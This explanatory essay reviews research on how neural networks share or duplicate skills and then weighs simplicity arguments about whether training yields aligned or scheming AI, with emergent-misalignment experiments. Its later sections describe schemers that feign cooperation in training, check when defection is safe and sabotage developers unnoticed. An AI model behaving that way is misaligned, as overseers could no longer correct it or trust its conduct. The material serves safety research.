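A recurrent network updates its state with the same weights at every time step, so two skills can share a process that unfolds over time. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) trained small recurrent networks on up to 15 tasks. In a typical task, the network receives a direction, remembers it, and responds in the same direction or the opposite one. A separate "rule" input indicates the current task.

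The networks remembered a direction using a ring of stable states, one for each direction. Driscoll and colleagues tested whether two tasks used the same ring by gradually changing the rule input from one task to the other and tracking the stable states. The ring moved smoothly without breaking up, so both tasks used one mechanism. Driscoll and colleagues call such a reusable pattern of activity a dynamical motif. Other motifs sort directions into two categories or turn a memory into a response.

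Sharing motifs in this way can let a network add tasks with very few new weights. A network of 128 units has 128 × 128 = 16,384 weights between its units, which every task can use. The rule input for each task adds only 128 weights. A new task that needs only existing motifs could therefore add as few as 128 weights, much as a planner needs only a short goal for each new task. After initial training, the networks could learn some new tasks quickly by reconfiguring motifs they already had.

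Networks almost ten times as large still shared motifs, so scarce capacity doesn't explain the sharing. Some tasks also had motifs of their own, and the analysis found no motif shared between responding immediately towards a stimulus and responding later in the opposite direction. Switching off one cluster of units affected only tasks with a delayed response, because the cluster was part of the motif for turning a memory into a response.

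### Six tasks in five language models

If the circuits for two tasks overlap, the tasks might use the same method, or they might only share components that every task needs. Li and Subramani (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* by switching off the circuit for one task and measuring how much performance on the others fell. They tested five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the name task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions.

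They found each circuit in three steps:

1. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, score every component's effect on the answer and keep the top 10 per cent.
2. Put a component in the task's circuit if it is among those kept for at least half of the examples.
3. Set the outputs of the whole circuit to zero and measure accuracy on 200 new examples.

They did this once with whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and once with single MLP neurons. They used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate effects from gradients in different ways.

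The specificity gap is the accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is turned off, minus the average accuracy lost when the circuit of one of the other five tasks is turned off. If circuits were specific to their tasks, the gap would be large.

| | Whole components | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |
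| Typical share of an example's circuit that is in the task's circuit, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| The same share, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |

Li and Subramani found that switching off another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as switching off the task's own circuit when the circuits were made of whole components, but far less when they were made of neurons. The difference remained when they set outputs to their averages instead of zero.

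The overlaps follow the same pattern. Under EAP-IG, the whole-component circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while their neuron circuits hardly overlapped. The tables of circuit sizes in the paper make it possible to compare the two levels for a single task. These are the figures for addition in the smallest Gemma model, averaged over the other five tasks:

| | Whole components | Single neurons |
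|---|---|---|
| Size of the addition circuit | 24 | 851 |
| Number also in another task's circuit | 20 | 25 |
| Additivity ratio, counted in these units | 0.13 | 0.97 |

The same skills in the same network thus seem to share almost all of their components or almost none, depending on the size of the components being counted.

Much of the overlap at the coarse level is unavoidable. Only 26 of this Gemma model's 234 components are MLP blocks, but they tend to have the largest effects. In the name task, an average example's circuit contains 22 of them. Any two sets of 22 blocks chosen from the same 26 share at least 18, whatever the blocks do.

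The low overlap between neuron circuits is also not conclusive evidence that the tasks share few neurons. A task's circuit includes only neurons that matter in at least half of its examples, so a neuron that matters in 30 per cent of addition examples and 30 per cent of logic examples is in neither circuit. About 96 per cent of the neurons that matter in a typical example are outside the task's circuit, and the comparison doesn't measure how many of those the tasks share.

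Several results depart from the general pattern:

- Switching off the neuron circuit for the name task did not reduce accuracy on that task at all. A further experiment suggests why. Using "features", which are patterns of activity that a separate network extracts, Li and Subramani found that the features common to most examples seemed to represent the sentence template. The features that picked out the right name differed from example to example.
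- The components found only in the addition circuit were specific to addition. Switching them off removed 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, the components that belonged only to one circuit did about as much damage elsewhere, or more.
- The two sets of science questions shared many neurons, with a Jaccard index between 0.35 and 0.56. They come from the same benchmark, so this is no surprise. No other pair exceeded 0.19.

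The two scoring methods often disagreed about which components matter. Their scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of 0.36. Their whole-component circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 between different tasks under EAP-IG. Changing the method therefore altered a circuit more than changing the task did, so an additivity ratio from any one set of circuits partly reflects the method used to find them.

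In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads belonged to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. Li and Subramani examined where the three heads attended at the point where the model gives its answer. The first put 76 per cent of its attention on the marker at the beginning of the text, which is common for a head with nothing to retrieve. The second divided its attention between that marker and the body of the prompt, and in multiple-choice tasks it attended strongly to the answer labels. The third put 74 per cent on the body of the prompt, including a large share on the problem's key words, such as digits in addition and people's names in the name task. These look like general-purpose functions that a program could store once for all six tasks. Li and Subramani did not examine what the 14 MLP blocks do.

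### Duplicated skills

A network can also learn the same function twice. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. A program could use one addition routine for both. To find the weights the network used for each sum, they froze the trained network and learned a mask that removed as many weights as possible while still letting the network compute that sum correctly. They then removed the weights the mask had kept.

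In one type of recurrent network, removing the weights for the first sum reduced accuracy on that sum to 2 per cent and left accuracy on the second at 100 per cent. The network had learned addition twice, in largely separate sets of weights, even when it received the pairs of numbers one after the other and could have used the same weights for both.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is difficult because the network would have to bring both pairs to the same place in the same format, which ordinary training doesn't favour. In their experiments, sharing depended more on whether two functions had the same inputs and outputs than on how similar the functions were. Addition and multiplication shared more weights near common inputs and outputs than in the middle of the network. Driscoll and colleagues may have found so much sharing because all their tasks used the same inputs and outputs.

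Spare capacity made duplication more likely in another experiment. Csordás and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled in a different order for each task. Only the first layer had to change, because it could unscramble the image for the rest of the network. Yet the network used mostly new weights for each new task until the free ones ran out. A network with spare capacity can therefore use far more weights than its skills require.

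### Extracting one skill

If each skill had its own components, removing the components for other skills would leave a small specialised network. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) tested this on networks that determine whether selected groups of bits contain an odd number of 1s. Each network learned two combined tasks, which used different bits. The researchers removed as many neurons as they could while keeping the first task recoverable with a little retraining. The second task was often partly recoverable too, so its circuit was entangled with the first task's circuit. The degree of entanglement varied with the random seed used for training.

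The network could do the first task without this entanglement. When Michaud and colleagues trained it further on that task alone, with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero, they could remove more neurons and could no longer recover the second task.

They also cut Llama-3.2-1B down to smaller models that predict Python code. For a given final size and amount of training data, removing neurons and then retraining on Python worked better than training a small model from scratch or training one to imitate a larger model. But removing neurons at random eventually worked about as well as removing those with the smallest estimated effect on Python. The method found no clear boundary between Python neurons and other neurons. The experiment did not measure what else the smaller models could still do, so it doesn't show how much Python shares with other skills.

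Training a network on one skill from the start can also fail to find a solution that exists, as it did with the small models that learned only to add. In one experiment, Michaud and colleagues trained networks to determine whether 16 bits contained an odd number of 1s, a task that combines four simpler tasks of checking four bits each. Of the 40 networks also trained on the simpler tasks, 27 learned the combined task, while none of the 40 trained only on the combined task did.

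### Shared location and shared information

When two skills' circuits overlap, the skills use the same part of the network, but they may use different information stored there. Each MLP block in the smallest Gemma model has 9,216 neurons and about 64 million weights. At 2 bits per weight, the rate Allen-Zhu and Li measured for facts, one block could hold about 127 million bits, easily enough for two unrelated skills of a million bits each. If both skills were stored there, the block would be in both circuits, but their description lengths would still add.

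Studying single neurons reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A neuron in this model has almost 7,000 weights, and two skills that use the same neuron may depend on different weights. Csordás and colleagues compare units to wires, which can carry signals for several functions while the weights do the computing. Superposition also lets unrelated features overlap in the same neurons.

Counting weights can also overstate the additivity ratio. The two adders that Csordás and colleagues found share few weights, so the ratio is high, but a program could store one adder and call it twice, which would bring the ratio close to 0. Compressing the trained network's file might not reveal this duplication, because two adders that developed separately can have quite different weights.

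Different circuits can also share a part that matters more than their differences. *Contextual entrainment* is the tendency of language models to reuse material from the prompt. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) searched for the attention heads behind it using several kinds of relation between words. Each search found a different set of heads, but the sets repeatedly shared a component that also worked for unrelated kinds of relation.

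The same attention head can do different things in different tasks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that when two styles of prompt presented the same task, 73 per cent of the heads in one group of task-related heads were the same, and these shared heads produced the same outputs. When different tasks used the same head, its outputs often differed.

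Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, studied how such a change comes about. Their prompts stated which of three connections between points A, B and C were present. One task was to determine whether there was a path from A through B to C, and another was to determine whether A was connected directly to C. They slightly changed the output of an attention head and measured the effect on later parts of the network. In one model, changing the question while keeping the facts and weights the same more than doubled the first head's influence on the third and reduced its influence on a later layer by about a fifth.

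In a second experiment, Mohapatra and Bassett asked two models either whether the first listed connection was present or whether the second was. They left the written question unchanged but added a fixed pattern to the activity in an early layer. Both models then answered the other question on all 512 prompts where the two questions had different answers. The later heads that had responded mainly to the first connection now responded mainly to the second.

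Tasks can share information even when a head changes role between them like this. A subroutine that looks up any fact it is given does something different on each call, but a program needs to store it only once. The added pattern acts like the instruction that specifies which fact to use, so the two tasks share description length even though the head responds to different facts. If a head instead used unrelated weights for each task, its role would also change, but the tasks would not share any description length.

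Pruning could test this more directly. One could prune three copies of a network as far as possible, keeping only the first skill in one copy, only the second in another and both in the third. If the pruned copies had 1,000, 800 and 1,400 neurons respectively, the additivity ratio would be (1,400 − 1,000) ÷ (1,800 − 1,000) = 0.5. These sizes would still be upper bounds, and they would be in neurons rather than bits, but two skills would no longer count as sharing a block merely because both occupied it. Michaud and colleagues pruned only for single skills, so their results don't give a ratio.

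## Simplicity arguments about aligned and scheming AI

Some arguments about AI safety start from the premise that training favours policies with short descriptions, and then compare the lengths of different policies. Nobody has written these policies down, so the comparison requires an assumption about how the lengths of skills, or of a policy's parts, combine. These arguments mostly concern program length, though several switch to parameters or computing steps.

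### Diverse tasks and internal search

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask when training would produce a mesa-optimizer, a learned network that searches possible outputs or plans for those that score well on some internal objective. That objective may differ from the one the developers intended. For example, an agent trained in mazes where every door is red might learn to look for red things instead of doors.

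Their compression argument is that a search procedure can replace a long list of stored answers. Suppose the path through a maze has 10,000 left-or-right turns that follow no pattern. Storing the path takes about 10,000 bits, but a program that finds a path through any maze fits in a few thousand. Strong pressure for short programs could therefore produce a general maze solver even if the training environment contained only one maze. As in the planner-plus-goals calculation, each stored answer adds length, while one search procedure handles every case. Hubinger and colleagues expect no such benefit for a classifier trained on random noise, because no shared procedure could produce its answers.

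They also give a toy formula, which measures the work of selecting a policy instead of its length. One bit of this work halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training can spend P bits on N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. A search procedure that contributes x bits of selection in whatever situation it meets costs f(x) bits to build, and training divides the remainder among the situations. Each situation then gets

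(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x bits.

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With ten situations, training without search gives each one 1,000 bits, while devoting all of P to search gives each only 100. With 1,000 situations, each gets 10 bits without search and still gets 100 with it.

The division by N assumes that work on one situation does not help with any other. If the 1,000 situations overlapped so much that they counted as only ten, training would do better without search. Such overlap is common in practice. In the experiments on languages, a model for 50 languages needed only about 2.6 times as many parameters as a model for one. The argument is strongest for tasks that a general search can solve but that have few reusable shortcuts.

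It also depends on ignoring running time. *Inner search processes are not compute efficient* gives the extreme example of bogosort, a short program that sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it happens to be in order. For 20 items, this takes about 2.4 billion billion shuffles on average. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the numbers in a computation whose size is fixed in advance. Steps that the network uses for search can't be used for anything else, so a collection of heuristics may score better even if its description is longer. The essay makes an exception for domains such as randomized mazes, which have no shortcuts to exploit.

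Hubinger and colleagues agree that a penalty on running time would work against mesa-optimizers. They also point out that gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and half a search procedure may bring no improvement. They compare gradient descent to evolution, which produced brains that plan. The analogy is limited because evolution selects DNA, which is far too short to specify a brain connection by connection, whereas gradient descent sets each weight directly.

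In 2019, some researchers thought that a network that played chess well without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Networks can now play at grandmaster level, choosing each move in a single forward pass. They don't need an external search program to do this, but their layers could still carry out a limited search.

### The length of a schemer

*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, defines schemers as AIs that try to score well in training specifically to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. A schemer and an aligned AI can behave identically during training, so the question is which one training is more likely to produce.

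Evan Hubinger argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) that the schemer has the shorter description. The argument treats a policy as three parts:

policy length = world model + optimization procedure + goal.

Any capable policy has to understand the world and make plans, so Hubinger assumes that these two parts are equally long in aligned and scheming policies and compares only the goals. An aligned policy has to specify everything its developers want. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, because cooperating during training helps it survive and pursue that goal later. The aligned policy therefore gets longer as the developers' wishes become more complicated, while the schemer stays the same length.

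This calculation adds the full length of the goal to the length of the world model. By the chain rule, it should add only K(goal | world model), which may be much smaller. Robert Kirk raises this problem in a comment on Hubinger's talk. A schemer has to know what the training process rewards to act accordingly, so its world model must already represent the developers' objective. An aligned policy with the same world model could refer to that representation.

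Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* probably takes more parameters to represent, but once a network has both concepts, an instruction to pursue *wabi-sabi* need not be longer than one to pursue pleasure. Carlsmith also imagines a world model as a numbered database of concepts. If the developers' goal is at location 12,634, its address takes 14 bits. A schemer can use any suitable goal, and if one of them is among the first 100 entries, its address takes at most 7 bits.

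The table compares three ways of counting. The lengths of the full definitions and the 50 bits for a schemer's extra reasoning are invented for illustration.

| What the policy stores besides the shared parts | Aligned | Schemer | Shorter policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full definition of its goal | 1,000,000 bits | 100 bits | Schemer, by 999,900 bits |
| The address of its goal in the world model | 14 bits | 7 bits | Schemer, by 7 bits |
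| The address, plus instructions for scheming | 14 bits | 57 bits | Aligned, by 43 bits |

If an AI's goal can be specified by pointing into its world model, a schemer has almost no simplicity advantage over an aligned AI, and a little extra code for scheming would make the aligned AI simpler. Kirk doubts, for instance, that turning a short-term goal into a long-term one is as easy as Hubinger suggests, because the policy must be able to plan that far ahead.

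Hubinger's talk contains a possible reply. A schemer's weights don't have to include a definition of what the developers want, because the schemer can work it out while running. The aligned policy might then have no ready-made concept to refer to. It could store an instruction to find out what the developers want and do it, but a short instruction may pick out the wrong thing. Hubinger compares this to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually but not always its mother. The disagreement is therefore about how many bits an instruction needs to pick out the right thing in every situation, which nobody has measured.

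Carlsmith suggests a rough upper limit of 50 bits on the difference, which would be enough to give each concept its own address even if a world model contained 2^50 of them. At one parameter per bit, that is one part in 20 billion of a trillion-parameter model. Even such a small difference could matter if training selected policies with probability proportional to 2^−K. An advantage of 7 bits would then make the schemer 128 times as likely, and 50 bits about a million billion times as likely. Carlsmith does not assume that training works this way. The differences are also small enough that changing the programming language could reverse the ranking.

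Any rule that an aligned policy needs in order to do well in training also adds to the schemer's length. This includes the rule that separates harmful from harmless requests in the refuse-or-comply example.

Schemers also have to do extra work, which Carlsmith says includes deciding to cooperate with training, checking whether it is safe to stop cooperating, and possibly sabotaging the developers without getting caught. In a network that performs 10,000 steps in sequence, ten steps of such reasoning would be 0.1 per cent of the total. Carlsmith estimates that a concept like honesty takes at most a million parameters, or 0.0001 per cent of a trillion-parameter model, even if the network has to store it a second time as a goal. He concludes that scheming probably uses more resources than it saves, but that both amounts could be too small to affect the outcome. The two percentages are only loosely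 comparable because there is no known way to convert steps into parameters, and a network might do the extra reasoning in parallel with other work.

If training selected strictly for the shortest description, the schemers it produced should have the simplest possible long-term goals, even if those goals were unrelated to their training. An AI trained to collect gold coins might want as much hydrogen as possible. Carlsmith is sceptical of this prediction, which counts against the strict version of the simplicity argument.

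### Counting policies and separating goals

In another version of the argument, most policies that do well in training should be schemers, because many goals lead to scheming and few lead to alignment. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that by the same counting, networks shouldn't be able to learn addition from examples. A function can fit the 992 four-digit additions used to train a network and give any answers to the other 99,999,008. Almost all such functions get most of those wrong, yet trained networks do learn to add.

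In the comments on the essay, Hubinger answers that one should count programs rather than functions. Suppose the rule for addition takes 1,000 bits and a memorised table takes 1,400. Among programs of 1,500 bits, 2^500 consist of the rule followed by 500 bits that have no effect, but only 2^100 consist of the table followed by 100 such bits. Counting programs therefore favours the shorter algorithm, and the argument again depends on whether schemers have shorter algorithms than aligned models. Critics in the same discussion saw no reason to expect such results about programs to apply to neural networks.

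Belrose and Pope also object to treating the goal as a separate part. A planner that works with any goal must keep information its current goal doesn't require, whereas a network trained as a whole can specialise. They expect training to produce a set of heuristics, which people may find convenient to describe as pursuing a goal.

This objection weakens the argument from the three-part sum even if networks do have goals. The shortest aligned policy need not consist of a separate world model, planner and goal, so each sum in Hubinger's comparison is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest policy of its kind. If specialisation could shorten the aligned policy by more bits than it shortens the schemer, the aligned policy might be shorter even though its three-part version is longer.

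### Many ways to divide the same policy

The length of a policy's goal also depends on where one draws the line between the goal and the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study an AI that tries to learn what a person wants from what the person does. They represent the person as a reward function R and a planner p that turns R into a policy π, so p(R) = π. The planner includes the person's biases and mistakes. They assume the AI knows π perfectly.

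Even then, π does not determine R, because for any reward function there is some planner that turns it into π. One might hope that the shortest pair is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that are almost as short as any pair can be but say nothing useful about the person:

| Planner | Reward function | Where the policy is stored |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows π | 0 for everything | In the planner |
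| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | In the reward function |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | In the reward function |

Any pair that produces π is also a description of π, so no pair can be shorter than K(π) by more than a constant. Each pair in the table adds only a few instructions to π, so these pairs are nearly the shortest possible. If π takes a million bits, the goal takes almost none of them in the first row and almost all of them in the second. Neither behaviour nor total length determines how much of the description belongs to the goal, so a comparison of goal lengths, like Hubinger's, needs evidence about the policy's internal structure.

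By the chain rule, the length of any pair is about K(π) + K(p,R|π). The second term is close to zero for the pairs in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable division is much more complex. It has to separate a person's mistakes from their preferences, and behaviour alone doesn't show which is which.

However, a complex division could be the shortest description of the behaviour. If people act as they do because a planning process works on a set of values, describing the process and the values may be the shortest way to generate π. The second term would then be close to zero for the intended pair as well. Otherwise, a similar argument would undermine physics. One could replace the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe with an empty initial state and a "law" that lists every event, but this doesn't show that the list is shorter than the real laws.

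This objection has less force against another of Armstrong and Mindermann's results. Behaviour stays the same if the reward function's sign is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it is given. For example, a person who always chooses tea over coffee might like tea and choose well, or hate tea and choose badly every time. The two descriptions differ by only a few bits, which is too little to choose between them on simplicity. A similar double reversal in physics would leave every prediction the same, but an AI that adopted the reversed reward function as its own goal would try to bring about the opposite of what the person wants.

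### Narrow and general misalignment

Experiments with language models allow a more direct comparison between two solutions to the same training task. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. In *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues investigated why this happens. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. Afterwards, about 60 per cent of its answers to medical questions gave bad advice, and about 40 per cent of its answers to general questions were misaligned.

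A model can learn the narrower solution of giving bad advice only about medicine, but this was difficult to train. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't work well. When bad advice made up a sixth of the data, the model still became generally misaligned. When the share was low enough to prevent this, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time. Turner, Soligo and colleagues succeeded by adding a penalty for any change in the model's responses outside medicine. Their model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

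They compared the narrow and general solutions in three formats: a single vector added to the model's activity, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter. There were three tests:

- **Efficiency.** They scaled each trained change up and down and measured the loss on the medical training data. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller change, as measured by the norm (overall size) of the added parameters.
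- **Robustness to noise.** They blended random noise into the added parameters. The narrow solution's loss rose faster at every noise level.
- **Stability in training.** They removed the penalty from a model that had learned the narrow solution and continued training. The model reverted to general misalignment.

None of these tests measures description length. Both solutions have the same number of parameters in each format, and a vector with a small norm can take as many bits to store as one with a large norm. The general solution also fits the training data better, so training might produce it even without any bias towards simplicity.

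The narrow solution needs an extra part, a router that must recognise medical questions and limit the bad behaviour to them. In the comments on the post, one of the researchers suggests that occasional routing errors could explain the higher loss, because the training loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose the general model always gives the training answer a probability of 0.8, for an average loss of 0.32 bits. The narrow model gives it 0.9 in 95 per cent of cases but only 0.01 in the 5 per cent where the router fails. Its average probability is higher, at about 0.86, but its loss is also higher, at 0.48 bits. Another participant asks why the router would fail at all, since language models are very good at recognising medical questions. The researchers had not yet tested the routing-error explanation.

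In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for other solutions by trying 29 learning-rate schedules on a model trained to give risky financial advice. No run had clearly better general alignment than another with similar or higher training loss. This suggests that ordinary training rarely finds the narrow solution, but it doesn't rule one out, and it covers only one model and one subject. They add that all the runs may have ended up near the same solution.

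They also found that the original model affected the outcome. Its internal activity on each question before the harmful training predicted 20 to 50 per cent of the variation across questions in how harmful the answers were afterwards. The relevant measure is therefore the number of bits needed to describe the change given the original model. General misalignment may take few bits because pretraining has already taught the model what a generally harmful speaker sounds like.

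The results have mixed implications for scheming. They show that training on a narrow task can produce a broad, unintended change in behaviour. But a schemer, like the narrow model, behaves differently in different circumstances, so it needs a router to detect when it can safely stop cooperating. If training tends to avoid routers that bring no benefit, that should make schemers less likely.

### How far training favours short descriptions

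The best evidence for a simplicity bias is that large networks generalise at all. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment that trained networks to fit their training data but fail on new data. These networks scored almost perfectly in training but below 53 per cent on a test where guessing gives 50. Their parameters were often close to those of an ordinary trained network, which scored 98.5 per cent. Ordinary training therefore found a solution that generalises, even though many solutions that fit the training data do not.

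Hubinger adds that the smallest networks able to fit their training data often generalise worst, and that performance on new data improves again as networks grow. If simple patterns are the ones that generalise, this suggests that larger networks find simpler solutions.

Carlsmith summarises work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that a network with random parameters is more likely to compute a simple function than a complex one, even before training. They connect this to a theorem called the Levin bound, which limits the probability of a function f to

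p(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c).

The theorem alone is weak evidence. Anyone who knows the probabilities can describe a function with a probability of one in a million in about 20 bits, so every likely function automatically has a short description given those probabilities. The bound also sets only a maximum probability, so a simple function can still be very unlikely. The experiments are stronger evidence because they measured simplicity independently of the probabilities, by how well a standard compression method shortened the function's list of outputs.

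However, nothing in ordinary training measures program length. According to *Inner search processes are not compute efficient*, gradient descent fixes the amount of computation and favours parameters with a small norm. Some apparent preferences for simplicity may also come from the data. Hubinger gives the example of image networks that classify objects by colour when shape would work equally well. A comment on the talk attributes a similar preference for texture to training on small, random parts of each picture, which show an object's texture but rarely its whole shape. With larger parts, networks learn to use shape. Hubinger replies that the outcome always depends on both the data and the network's biases.

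A bias towards simple functions doesn't imply a compact network either. The networks that learned two separate adders computed a function with a short description but stored it wastefully. This is a problem for the compression argument, because only pressure to simplify the network's internal mechanism would replace a large set of heuristics with one search procedure. The evidence for simplicity bias is more relevant to scheming, because a schemer and an aligned policy compute functions that differ on inputs outside training. But that evidence comes from comparing functions that differ enormously in complexity, such as a rule for addition and a table of arbitrary answers. It doesn't show whether training would respond to a difference of 7 bits, or even 50, between two policies that each take trillions of bits to describe.
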